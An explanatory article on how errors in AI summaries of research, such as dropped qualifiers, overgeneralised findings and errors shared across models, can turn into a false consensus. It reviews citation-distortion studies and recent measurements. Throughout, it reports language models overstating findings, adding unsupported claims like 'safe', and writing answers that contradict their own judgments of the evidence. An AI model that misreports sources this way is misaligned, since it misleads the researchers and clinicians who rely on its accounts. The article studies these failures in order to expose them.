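# How false beliefs spread through research communities that rely on AI summaries

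## How a research community can come to share a false belief

Members of a research community build on each other's published results. Each of them can repeat only a few of the experiments their field relies on, so they learn most of what they know about it from papers and reviews. They now leave part of that reading to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which can condense a paper, or a few hundred papers, into a paragraph. If the paragraph is wrong, everyone who relies on it can end up with the same mistake.

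### The terms

A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and getting three different wrong dates. They trace such answers to two causes. First, birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. The mathematics of training implies that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Second, further training could in principle remove the habit, but most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A model that always guesses therefore outscores an equally knowledgeable one that says when it doesn't know.

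Researchers use the word "hallucination" in two senses, which *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tries to bring together. In work on translation and summarisation, a hallucination is a statement that the source text does not support, even if it is true. Elsewhere the word usually means a statement that is factually false. If a news article reports that a company missed analysts' expectations, a summary stating that the company beat them is a hallucination in the first sense. A summary that accurately repeats a paper's mistake matches its source but is still false. This difference matters to a research community because checking a summary against its sources will not catch a mistake that is already in print.

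A *shared summary* is a single AI-generated text that many people read in place of the paper or literature it covers, such as a digest that a journal's website generates once and shows to every visitor. A *task-specific view* is a text generated from the same sources for one reader's question or purpose. For example, a doctor who asks about doses and a statistician who asks about sample size would get different accounts of the same trial.

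*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, either by acting on its errors or by missing what it leaves out. For example, a doctor might prescribe a dangerous combination of drugs because the software gave no warning. *Overreliance* means accepting AI output when it is wrong, as when a student copies a false date from a chatbot into an essay. *Underreliance* means rejecting AI output when it is right.

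*Correlated errors* are errors that several sources or models make together, so that their agreement is weak evidence of truth. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested language models on legal questions and found that the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A lawyer who asked several of them for a second opinion would often have received the same wrong answer again. A *false consensus* occurs when a whole community agrees on a false claim.

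### The path of an error

Suppose that a paper reports that a compound slowed the growth of tumours in mice. An error about it could travel in five steps:

1. A language model writes the error. Its summary of the paper leaves out the mice and states that the compound slows the growth of tumours.
2. A reader accepts it. A scientist who is preparing an article finds the summary plausible and does not open the paper.
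3. The reader publishes it. The sentence goes into the introduction of the article, with a citation to the mouse study.
4. Later summaries draw on the publication. When another scientist asks a model about the compound, the model retrieves the new article, which makes no mention of mice.
5. Repetition passes for confirmation. After a few more rounds a newcomer finds the claim in a dozen papers and takes them for a dozen findings, although only one laboratory ever did an experiment.

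Nobody in this story lies, and each person does something that scientists do every day. Once the error is published, it becomes much harder to remove because it is now a source. Language models sometimes draw on sources that no careful reader would trust. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025), a commentary on AI hallucinations, opens with an example from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview, the generated text that appears with search results, presented an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Few readers probably believed that claim, but a missing qualifier about mice is far less conspicuous, and the people most likely to notice it are those who already know the original paper.

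A dozen papers making the same claim would be strong evidence if a dozen groups had investigated it independently. If the papers all rely on one summary, they are no stronger evidence than that summary, and a newcomer to the field can't easily tell the difference. The number of papers is a useful guide to whether a claim is true only when someone in the chain has checked the original evidence.

### Why "hallucination-like", and where the likeness ends

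A community at the end of this process resembles a language model that hallucinates. Its members state a claim fluently and confidently, often with a citation, but they base it on earlier text of the same kind and have no observation to support it. The term "hallucination-like" describes this condition whether or not a language model played any part in it.

The comparison is limited because scientists can open the cited paper and see that it is about mice, or repeat the experiment. A language model answering from its training alone can do neither, though one with a search tool can at least retrieve the paper. Research communities also include people who disagree, and one of them may publish a refutation.

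Scientists and AI programs also differ in motive. Shao points out that researchers usually explain human misinformation by cognitive bias, motivated reasoning or an intention to deceive, none of which applies to a program without beliefs or aims. Scientists have careers and grants that may depend on a claim, which gives some of them a reason to defend it and others, in principle, a reason to attack it. How well the attackers fare is partly an empirical question, with evidence from well before the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

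### Unfounded authority before AI

In the best-known study, *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg examined a belief about sporadic inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The belief was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, the protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the fibres. At least 200 journal articles had stated this belief, and it guided research and treatment trials.

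Greenberg searched the English-language papers in PubMed, the main index of medical literature, up to October 2007. He found 242 that made statements about the relevant molecules in this disease, and collected all these statements and the 675 citations given for them. He sorted the papers by whether they contained experimental data on the question, and marked each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. A colleague checked 17% of the papers, including all those with primary data. Greenberg used the citations to map which papers cited which for this one claim. He then calculated which papers had the most authority in the map, using a method similar to how search engines rank web pages.

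The ten most authoritative papers all supported the claim, but only four contained experimental data on it, and those four came from a single laboratory. Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of these, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients in total. Of those patients, 28 had no affected muscle fibres, and the other seven had five or fewer in tissue samples that typically contain thousands. Of the 214 citations to experimental data, the four supportive papers received 94% and the six critical ones 6%. Other authors left out the critical findings without rebutting them.

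Meanwhile the belief grew. Between 1996 and 2007 the number of supportive citations rose sevenfold, to 636. The number of citation paths, meaning chains in which one paper cites a second, which may cite a third, and so on, rose 777-fold to 220,553. Four review papers by one research group, with no new data in them, lay on 95% of all paths. Greenberg named the distortions that he found, and most of them would be familiar to anyone who has followed up a footnote:

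| Distortion | What authors do | Example in the β amyloid literature |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Ignore papers that conflict with the claim | One group never again cited its own conflicting data, while making 104 citations to other experimental papers on β amyloid |
| Amplification | Support the claim with papers that have no data on it | A single review lay on 63% of all citation paths |
| Citation diversion | Cite a paper but change its meaning | Three papers cited as confirmation a study that found none of the protein in three of five patients |
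| Citation transmutation | Turn a hypothesis into a fact by citing it | A suggestion that deposits "may represent early changes" became a statement that they come first |
| Dead end citation | Cite papers that do not address the claim | Nine of 37 citations for the idea that β amyloid appears early |
| Back door invention | Pass off abstracts as full, peer-reviewed papers | 17 citations to 12 such abstracts |

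Greenberg groups the last four as forms of invention, along with "title invention", in which a paper's title announces experimental results that the paper does not report. Eight of the nine funded grant proposals that the US National Institutes of Health released to Greenberg also contained citation bias or invention, and some used an invented fact to justify the request for money.

To see how much the omissions mattered, Greenberg simulated a literature in which every supportive statement also cited the critical findings available at the time. In this simulation, five of the six neglected papers became authorities too. The claim's dominance therefore depended on authors leaving out the critical findings.

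Greenberg suggests that the belief may have been an information cascade, in which people see more advantage in adopting the prevailing view than in acting on what they know privately. Adopting it makes publishing easier, and funders want a strong hypothesis based on the current literature. The tests that Kalai and colleagues describe create a similar incentive, because they reward a confident answer but not a blank one. Many authors, however, may not have known about the critical data, because no review article mentioned them. The reviews had the same effect as a shared AI summary. Scientists who relied on them would all have missed the same six papers, and a language model asked to condense the reviews would have left those papers out too.

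The study has limits. Greenberg examined belief in the claim but did not test it experimentally, so he showed that its authority was unfounded, not that it was false. Other readers might also have classified some statements differently.

Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, used the same approach and also tested the numbers. They studied two figures that open many papers on water and food: irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of the fresh water that people withdraw. Among 3,693 documents from 1966 to 2024, only about 1.5% of those cited for the figures offered original data. About 80% of citation paths for the crop figure, and 60% for the water figure, ended in documents that either asserted the number without support or did not contain it. For example, at least six documents cited a 2014 United Nations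 report for a 40% figure that is not in it.

When Puy and colleagues recalculated the shares from the available datasets and models, they got 18 to 50% for crops (using wheat and maize) and 45 to 90% for water. The 70% figure for water may well be close to the truth, but papers had presented it with a precision the data didn't support. A reader who saw it in hundreds of papers would have had no hint of the range.

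Another case comes from surgery. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reviews operations to remove colorectal cancer that has spread to the lungs, and includes a citation analysis of 51 follow-up studies. The reviewers found a "frenzy of mutual citation amongst authors with shared beliefs", and only two citations to an article that questioned whether the operation works. The investigators in these cases did not choose their claims at random, so their work cannot show how common such beliefs are. It does show that scientists can publish and repeat an unsupported claim even when no AI is involved.

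### How much scientists now use AI

Language models introduce a new source of errors and can produce summaries with almost no effort. How much this matters depends on how many scientists read those summaries. A 2025 survey of researchers worldwide, cited by Aiken and colleagues (2026), found that 58% used AI tools in their work, up from 37% a year before, but only 27% thought they had adequate training. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined a survey of over 600 scientists with data on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini. Nearly half of the scientists reported using some form of AI every day, and the average time saved was almost seven hours a week. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that only 7.2% used it rarely or never, and notes that recruitment through online panels may have drawn in too many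 heavy users.

The closest evidence on reading comes from OpenAI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages. Reading and learning accounted for 28%, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. That category covers more than summaries of papers, and people who sign up for such a plan are presumably keener on AI than their colleagues.

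Scientists check AI output at least some of the time. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, 89% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a tenth of the time saved checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter, as Codreanu told Hall. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is less than two hours. The scientists in OpenAI's study asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. They may have checked other answers outside the chat, for example by opening the original paper.

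Peer review, in which other scientists assess a paper before a journal accepts it, should catch some of the errors that the author misses. But the Chinese science journalist 许 (2026) reported in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* that more than a quarter of the scientists in the OpenAI study used AI to evaluate manuscripts, a practice that many journals restrict or forbid.

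## Summaries that claim more than the study found

A summary can mislead by leaving out important details, such as the fact that the study was done in mice, even when everything in the summary has some basis in the paper.

### How a finding gets broader

Suppose that researchers test a herbal extract on older women who sleep badly. Their result could reach a reader in any of four versions:

| Version | Qualifiers lost since the version above |
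|---|---|
| Among 84 women over 60 with mild insomnia, those who took the extract for eight weeks fell asleep 11 minutes sooner on average than those who took a placebo. | None (this is the sentence in the paper) |
| The extract helped older women with insomnia fall asleep sooner. | The number of women, "mild", the eight weeks, the 11 minutes and the placebo |
| The extract helps people with insomnia fall asleep sooner. | The past tense, which tied the result to one trial, and the restriction to older women |
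| People with insomnia should consider taking the extract. | The line between a result and advice, which also depends on side effects, cost and other treatments |

A summariser can get from the first version to the third without inventing anything, because the extract did help the older women in the trial, and they did have insomnia. But a young man with severe insomnia who reads the third version will think research has shown that the extract works for people like him, and he will probably expect a benefit of more than 11 minutes. The researchers never gave it to a man, or to anyone with severe insomnia. If the extract doesn't work for them, the summary has led him to a false belief.

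The third version is a *generic*, a present-tense statement about a whole category with no "some", "most" or percentage to limit it. Generics are ambiguous. "Children like sweets" may mean some children, most children or all of them, and readers have to decide which.

Looking up the citation would expose an invented reference, but it doesn't help much with a broadened claim, because the reader finds a real paper about the right extract, with a result in the right direction. To spot the broadening, the reader has to compare the claim with the paper's own wording and know that "over 60" and "mild" matter. Fact-checking software may miss it too. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) distinguishes overclaims, which overstate the scope, exclusivity or certainty of a finding and are usually too loose to be worth checking as facts, from claims that a checker cannot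 verify against any evidence. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, uses the term "weak hallucination" for text that states no false fact but misrepresents how strong the evidence is.

### The 4,900 summaries

In the largest study of this fault, *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. They took the 25 most recent research abstracts, as of December 2023, from each of eight leading journals. Four were general medical journals, such as *The Lancet*, and four published research from several sciences or from psychology, such as *Nature*. The models wrote 4,300 summaries of these 200 abstracts under various instructions and settings. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek wrote the other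 600, which summarized 100 full-length articles on clinical studies.

Peters and Chin-Yee used three main prompts. In the simple one, they only asked the model for a summary. In the "systematic" one, they told it to take a deep breath and work step by step, wording that had improved accuracy in earlier research. In the accuracy prompt, they told it not to introduce any inaccuracies.

Two coders then checked each text's claims about its results for generics, findings in the present tense, and recommendations. They classed a text's conclusion as "generalised" if it contained at least one of these. They counted a model as overgeneralising when its summary had a generalised conclusion and the original text did not. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and mostly agreed (kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.79 to 0.95).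 The coders did not judge whether a broader claim was true, or whether the evidence might have justified it.

One of the medical abstracts reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without an effect on body mass index. The summary by Meta's model LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in these patients. It left out the dose, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index, and added the word "safe", which was not in the abstract's conclusion.

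Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. Most of the models' summaries of the same abstracts had far more:

| Model | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

The study's most quoted result, that the worst models overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases, comes from the last three rows. This range is the increase over the 20 abstracts that were already general, from DeepSeek with the simple prompt (46 minus 20) to LLaMA 3.3 with the accuracy prompt (93 minus 20). The changes were overwhelmingly towards generalisation. With the simple prompt, LLaMA 3.3 introduced a generalised conclusion in 71 summaries and removed an existing one in only two summaries.

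Across all the abstracts, six of the ten models generalised significantly more than the original authors. The exceptions were GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three versions of Claude. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, which Peters and Chin-Yee tentatively attribute to training on human ratings. If raters prefer answers that sound confident and widely applicable, a model will learn to produce them. The study did not test this explanation, which resembles Kalai and colleagues' account of why models guess instead of answering "I don't know".

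The prompt asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with the simple prompt (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. Peters and Chin-Yee guess that mentioning inaccuracies may have backfired, as telling someone not to think of a pink elephant does. They tested only one wording, so a different request for accuracy might have worked better.

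The 100 full-length articles also had human summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical specialists summarise new research for clinicians. The human summaries did not generalise significantly more than the articles themselves. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The ratio ranged from about 2 for one version of GPT-4 Turbo to about 29 for DeepSeek.

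Both the paper and a press release, Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, describe the models as nearly five times as likely to generalise. That figure compares odds, which are the number of summaries with a generalised conclusion divided by the number without one. Odds rise much faster than percentages, but many readers will take the figure to mean five times as many summaries. If 40 of 100 human summaries had generalised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 76 of 100, which is a large difference but less than twice as many.

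### How readers take a general statement

A missing qualifier does less harm if readers supply it themselves. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested whether readers do this. They took 18 conclusions from recent psychology and medicine papers and wrote each in three forms: as a generic ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense, and with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". They showed these to 192 laypeople (people with at most an undergraduate degree) and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, most of them in psychology or biomedicine. Participants rated on five-point scales how widely each conclusion applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to use it, for example by sharing it. The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

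Overall, findings seemed to apply more widely when stated as generics than in the past tense, by about a third of a point. Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated generics as applying less widely than laypeople did, by 0.32 and 0.48 points respectively, whereas ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them as applying more widely, by 0.25 and 0.53 points. ChatGPT-5's credibility ratings were also more than a point higher than laypeople's. These ratings are consistent with the models' tendency to write generics in summaries, though they don't show that a model believes anything.

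When a finding was written in the past tense instead of the generic form, psychologists also lowered their rating of how widely it applied by about half a point more than laypeople did. A summary that changes "reduced" to "reduces" therefore removes a signal that expert readers use. Experts may be less cautious about findings outside their own field. Scientists from other disciplines gave generics ratings between those of the psychologists and the laypeople, but there were too few of them to tell whether they really differed from laypeople. This matters because summaries are most useful to people who don't already know the literature.

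Participants also chose the best wording for a statistically significant result with a medium-sized effect. Among the humans, 64% chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment". One participant defended the longer wording because the result was "1 research finding of 1 study done in 1 specific way on 1 population". ChatGPT-5 picked the version without the qualifier 52% of the time, on the grounds that it was confident and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek's choices mostly matched the humans'.

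### Is generalising part of the job?

In the blog post *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch argues that Peters and Chin-Yee may have measured a difference in genre between abstracts and summaries. Abstracts are short and cautious by design, whereas readers expect a summary to explain what a finding means. Scientists generalise too, especially in the discussion sections of their papers, and research could hardly progress otherwise. Counting every step beyond an abstract's wording as an error therefore makes ordinary inference look like distortion.

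The study's data partly support him. Of the 100 abstracts from the non-medical journals, 88 already contained a generalised conclusion. Because the coders did not assess the evidence, nobody can say how many of the broadened claims were wrong, though some were surely reasonable. The Utrecht press release goes too far in saying that the chatbots produced "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, since the coders measured only how broad the claims were.

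The comparison with human summaries is harder to dismiss. Those in *NEJM Journal Watch* told doctors what a study meant while generalising about as often as the original articles, so summaries evidently don't need to generalise more. Grawitch fairly replies that summaries for clinicians are unusually restrained, and Peters and Chin-Yee concede that press officers might do worse. Journalists might too. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings "in an analysis of 4,900 summaries", but the comparison with experts covered only 600 summaries, all of medical articles and none by Llama.

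Abstracts are also not always as cautious as Grawitch suggests. Thelwall had a language model, GPT-OSS 120B, rate how strongly papers in eight journals from the publisher MDPI stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. The discussion was the most restrained of the three in every journal except those for the humanities and the social sciences. The ratings come from one model and cover one publisher, but they suggest that when a paywall limits a chatbot to the abstract, it starts from a stronger claim than the one in the paper's discussion.

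The reader of a summary cannot tell whether a generalisation is reasonable. To judge whether the sleep extract would help young men, the reader needs to know that the trial included only women over 60, which the third version leaves out. When an author generalises in a discussion section, readers can check the methods in the same paper.

### Current models

All ten models in the 2025 study are now old. When Grawitch tried the same three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the generalisations did not reliably appear, though he calls this test anecdotal. Larger studies from 2026 use different measures, so their percentages can't be compared with the earlier ones to show a trend, but all still find summaries or rewrites that depart from the source.

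*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The texts included long documents, European legislation and science news. Three people rated each summary without knowing who or what had written it. They ranked the human summary above the model's 66 to 90% of the time, depending on the model. They also scored the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for faithfulness to the source and for informativeness. GPT-5.4 and Claude scored higher than the humans on coherence, so readers who judge a summary by how well it reads would tend to trust the less faithful one.

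On science news, the result depended on how Liu and colleagues checked the claims. When they used only the source article, the human summaries scored below the models' average because human writers had added background that was not in the article. The human summaries' scores recovered once the checkers could consult outside sources. A tool that flags everything in a summary that is not in the source will therefore penalise helpful explanations. The models' additions were more often fabricated.

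Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied lost qualifiers more directly in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measuring whether a rewritten text is as certain as the original. They had models paraphrase 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and rewrite them as if for *The New York Times*. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged which version sounded more certain. The 129 people who checked a sample of these judgments agreed only weakly with one another, but the model matched their average opinion better than a typical participant did.

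Five widely used models changed the certainty of 38 to 64% of the paraphrases and 44 to 75% of the news versions. News articles that people had written about the same findings did so in 24% of cases, though journalists had other information and other aims, so the comparison is rough. Larger models still had the problem, but not always in the same direction:

| Model | News versions with changed certainty | News versions more certain than the source |
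|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70% | 50% |

GPT-5.4 weakened findings about twice as often as it strengthened them, which is also a distortion but not a bias towards bold claims. That bias was clearer when the five smaller models rewrote or summarised whole texts, in this case 500 academic abstracts. They changed the certainty of 15 to 25% of the claims, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues have not yet validated this part of their method against human judgments.

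Each model also paraphrased its own output five times, much as text passes from a summary to an article and into the next summary. Most of the change to scientific findings came in the first round, but changes to sentences from X-ray reports accumulated. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the X-ray sentences more certain than the original after one round, and 40% after five.

Later results cast doubt on some of the practical advice from 2025. Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude, whose summaries stayed closest to the originals, and a *temperature* of 0, the setting at which a model's output is least random. In their data this setting cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. But Belem and colleagues found that it increased distortion, and that Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the worst models at writing news. The studies may disagree because the first measured how broad the claims were and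 the second how certain they were. LLaMA 3.3 70B, the worst generaliser in 2025, made single scientific sentences less certain as often as more certain in the later study. Telling the models to keep the original degree of certainty, along with two other instructions, lowered the share of distorted news versions from 64% to 42%. The remaining errors raised and lowered certainty about equally often, so most of the bias was gone.

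Most recently, in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six models (GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1) whether anyone had already studied a given research question. The 40 questions came from papers that a conference on language models had just accepted, so peer reviewers had in effect judged them novel. The models could search only for earlier work. One question was whether a model can use a handful of each person's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share in a conversation. GPT-6 Sol answered "Yes—substantially" and cited a real paper, but that paper had tested other privacy settings and used far more of each person's history.

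In 43 cases the models described a paper as answering the question, or as differing from it in only one important respect. GPT-6 Astra checked these descriptions independently and found 34 of them wrong. When Zyskind had the models compare each cited paper with the question as a separate task, usually with the full text, they rejected 31 of the 34. The models could evidently recognise a paper's limits but did not take them into account when writing an ordinary answer. Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be open when it had to answer yes or no, but stated this plainly in only 8% of its normal answers. In a wider comparison of 22 models, the more capable ones judged the questions more accurately but had larger gaps between what they judged and what they stated in normal answers.

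Assembling the answer from the yes-or-no judgment and the separate checks closed most of the gap, raising Astra's rate of plain statements from 8% to 95%. Most of the questions were about machine learning, and AI models did all the grading, so the exact figures may not hold in medicine or biology.

Such overstatement could mislead a field about which questions it has already answered. Zyskind had other AI models stand in for researchers, read the answers and decide what to do about the project. When the question was not plainly described as open, 84% of them advised explaining how the project differed from earlier work, compared with 23% when it was. Only one answer in 240 led a model to advise dropping the project. Zyskind did not test how human researchers would react.

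## Summaries written for each reader, and the errors models share

If everybody reads the same summary, a claim it broadens can reach a whole field. A language model can just as easily write a separate text for each reader, so no single summary reaches everyone. A small group in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems, wants research to work this way, mainly for reasons that have little to do with errors.

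### One insight, many formal statements

Groundless's programme, Live Theory, began with a researcher who writes under the name Sahil. Its supporters expect AI to become so cheap that people will no longer need to agree on one standard version of an idea, because a model can rewrite it for whoever needs it. On its website, Groundless compares this to conference invitations. Organisers used to send everyone a template with a gap for the first name, but they can now describe what the invitation should achieve and let a model write a different email to each guest. Supporters also imagine a model using an author's instructions to write a different economics textbook for each student.

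Adiga (2025), in *Live Conversational Threads*, presents a prototype that applies the idea to conversations between researchers:

1. The program follows a live conversation and splits it into threads, each with a short summary. It draws them as a network, with arrows showing how one topic led to another.
2. A participant who senses that the group may have hit on something marks that point, either aloud or in the interface.
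3. Another researcher who wants to use the insight describes their own interests or the problem they are working on.
4. A language model combines the marked insight with that description and writes a formal statement for that researcher, such as a causal diagram or a mathematical proof.

Suppose the marked insight is about deception by AI systems. A researcher who studies the inner workings of models might get a definition based on what a model represents internally, and one who designs tests might get a definition based on how a model's answers change when it is observed. Adiga argues that an ordinary theory has to leave out such differences because it keeps only what all its uses have in common. For a concept as abstract as deception, that may leave nothing useful, and Adiga sees no serious candidate for a single definition. Separate definitions can keep these details.

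Adiga also draws on the mathematician Terence Tao, who says experienced mathematicians reason largely by intuition and then translate the result into formal language, "possibly incorrectly". Live Theory would let people share the intuition and leave the translation to a machine. In Adiga's demonstration, one AI model wrote a proof and another used it to produce a version that passed the proof checker Lean. Lean checks that a conclusion follows from its definitions, but not whether those definitions capture what the people in the conversation meant. A colleague of Adiga's is working on a separate tool for judging whether a formal statement suits its situation.

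Adiga worries that people who treat AI as an answering machine will become passive and helpless, "leading to unwarranted trust in AI systems". The prototype is meant to counter this by leaving people to decide which insights matter. Groundless also warns about hallucinations, people projecting meaning onto AI output, and a future in which competing, fragmented views of safety make it harder to guarantee anything. But a researcher who receives a polished proof about their own problem may trust it more. Sahil's case for Live Theory assumes that AI's error rate will fall, and Adiga's post does not test how often the formal statements are wrong.

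### When there is no common text

Suppose a hundred doctors ask a model about a trial of a blood thinner, and the model wrongly tells them that the trial included patients with kidney disease. If they had all read one summary on a journal's website, a single kidney specialist who knew the trial could have reported the error, and the journal could have corrected the page for everyone. When the model writes a separate summary for each doctor, the specialist can correct only one copy. The error remains in other doctors' summaries, and nobody knows which ones, because some may mention kidney disease in the first line and others only in a remark about doses.

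The doctors also can't find the error by comparing their summaries, because each summary is written for a different task and is meant to differ from the others. A doctor whose summary doesn't mention kidney disease will assume that the model left it out as irrelevant, whereas a difference between two copies of the same summary would show at once that something had gone wrong.

Agreement among colleagues also becomes misleading. If a colleague repeats a sentence you have read, you can guess that you share a source. But when five colleagues make the same claim in different words, with different examples, each seems to have read the trial, even if they have all read only AI summaries. Greenberg could trace the citations he followed back to a single laboratory because they were public. Nobody can trace a summary that a model writes for one person unless someone keeps it.

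Separate texts do have an advantage. A random slip by the model in one of them misleads only one doctor, and the other ninety-nine can correct that doctor. Live Conversational Threads also keeps the marked insight that all the versions come from, so someone could correct it and regenerate them. This would not fix mistakes the model made while adapting the insight, or work people had already based on an old version.

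### Five readers

How much protection separate texts offer depends on whether their errors are as different as their wording. Take five scientists who each read their own view of a paper, and suppose that each view has a 20% chance of being wrong about whether a treatment worked. If the errors are independent, the chance that they mislead a majority is the sum of three cases:

- exactly three wrong views: 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 5.12%
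- exactly four: 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.64%
- all five: 0.2⁵ = 0.03%

The total is about 5.8%. If any misreading by the model is instead the same for everyone, the five views are right or wrong together, and the chance is 20%. The true chance is probably between these two figures. The middle column below assumes a 10% chance that the model misreads the paper for everyone. When it doesn't, each view has a separate 11% chance of being wrong, which keeps each reader's total risk at 20%.

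| | Independent errors | Half the risk shared | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one reader has a wrong view | 67% | 50% | 20% |
| A majority has a wrong view | 5.8% | 11% | 20% |
| All five have a wrong view | 0.03% | 10% | 20% |
| Chance that the views are wrong, given that all five agree | 0.1% | 17% | 20% |

In every column, one reader in five is wrong on average. Independent errors affect a group more often, but the reader who is wrong usually has colleagues who will object, while a shared error leaves nobody to object. The last row is the most worrying for a research community. Five independent views that agree are almost certainly right, but if even half of their risk of error is shared, their agreement is only slightly better evidence than a single view.

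### How alike the errors are

In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested whether models agree about things that do not exist. They had 13 models from four families (GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3) make up concepts in 17 college subjects and write multiple-choice questions about them, each with a supposedly correct answer. One question was about which two particles take part in the "Peterson interaction", a made-up physics concept. For half of the 8,840 questions, the model first wrote a textbook-style paragraph about the concept. The researchers then gave each question to all the models in a new session, with the options shuffled and without the paragraph.

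The models chose the intended answer 54% of the time on the questions written directly and 86% of the time on those based on a paragraph they had never seen. Guessing would have scored 25%. Some of the models' success came from clues in the wording. For example, the right option tended to be the longest, though always picking the longest would not explain the models' scores. But when Zhou and colleagues tried 340 of the questions themselves, they got only 35% and 55% on the two types.

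Over 90% of the invented concepts returned nothing relevant in a Google search, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them. Zhou and colleagues suspect that models trained on much the same text extend it in similar ways, but they did not establish the cause. Models could often identify an invented paragraph as fiction when asked directly, yet they still answered questions about it. The experiment exaggerates the problem in one respect, because the researchers told the models to invent things and present them as real. The models tested were from 2023 and 2024.

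*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* deals with real questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the answers that models had given on two leaderboards, public rankings based on test scores. For every pair of models, they took the questions that both had answered wrongly and counted how often both had picked the same wrong option:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random picks |
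|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. A field that moves to better models will see fewer errors, but more of those that remain may be the same across models. Kim and colleagues also had models mark each other's answers. The marking model overrated weaker models because it accepted mistakes it shared with them. A second model that checks a summary could fail in the same way.

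The 60% applies only to questions that both models got wrong, so it does not mean that a second opinion is wrong 60% of the time. Random picks are also a weak baseline, because test writers include tempting wrong options on purpose, and students would often choose the same ones.

Several studies from 2026 measure how reliable agreement between models is. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which a standard formula converts into about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian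 Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model (90.5%), even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

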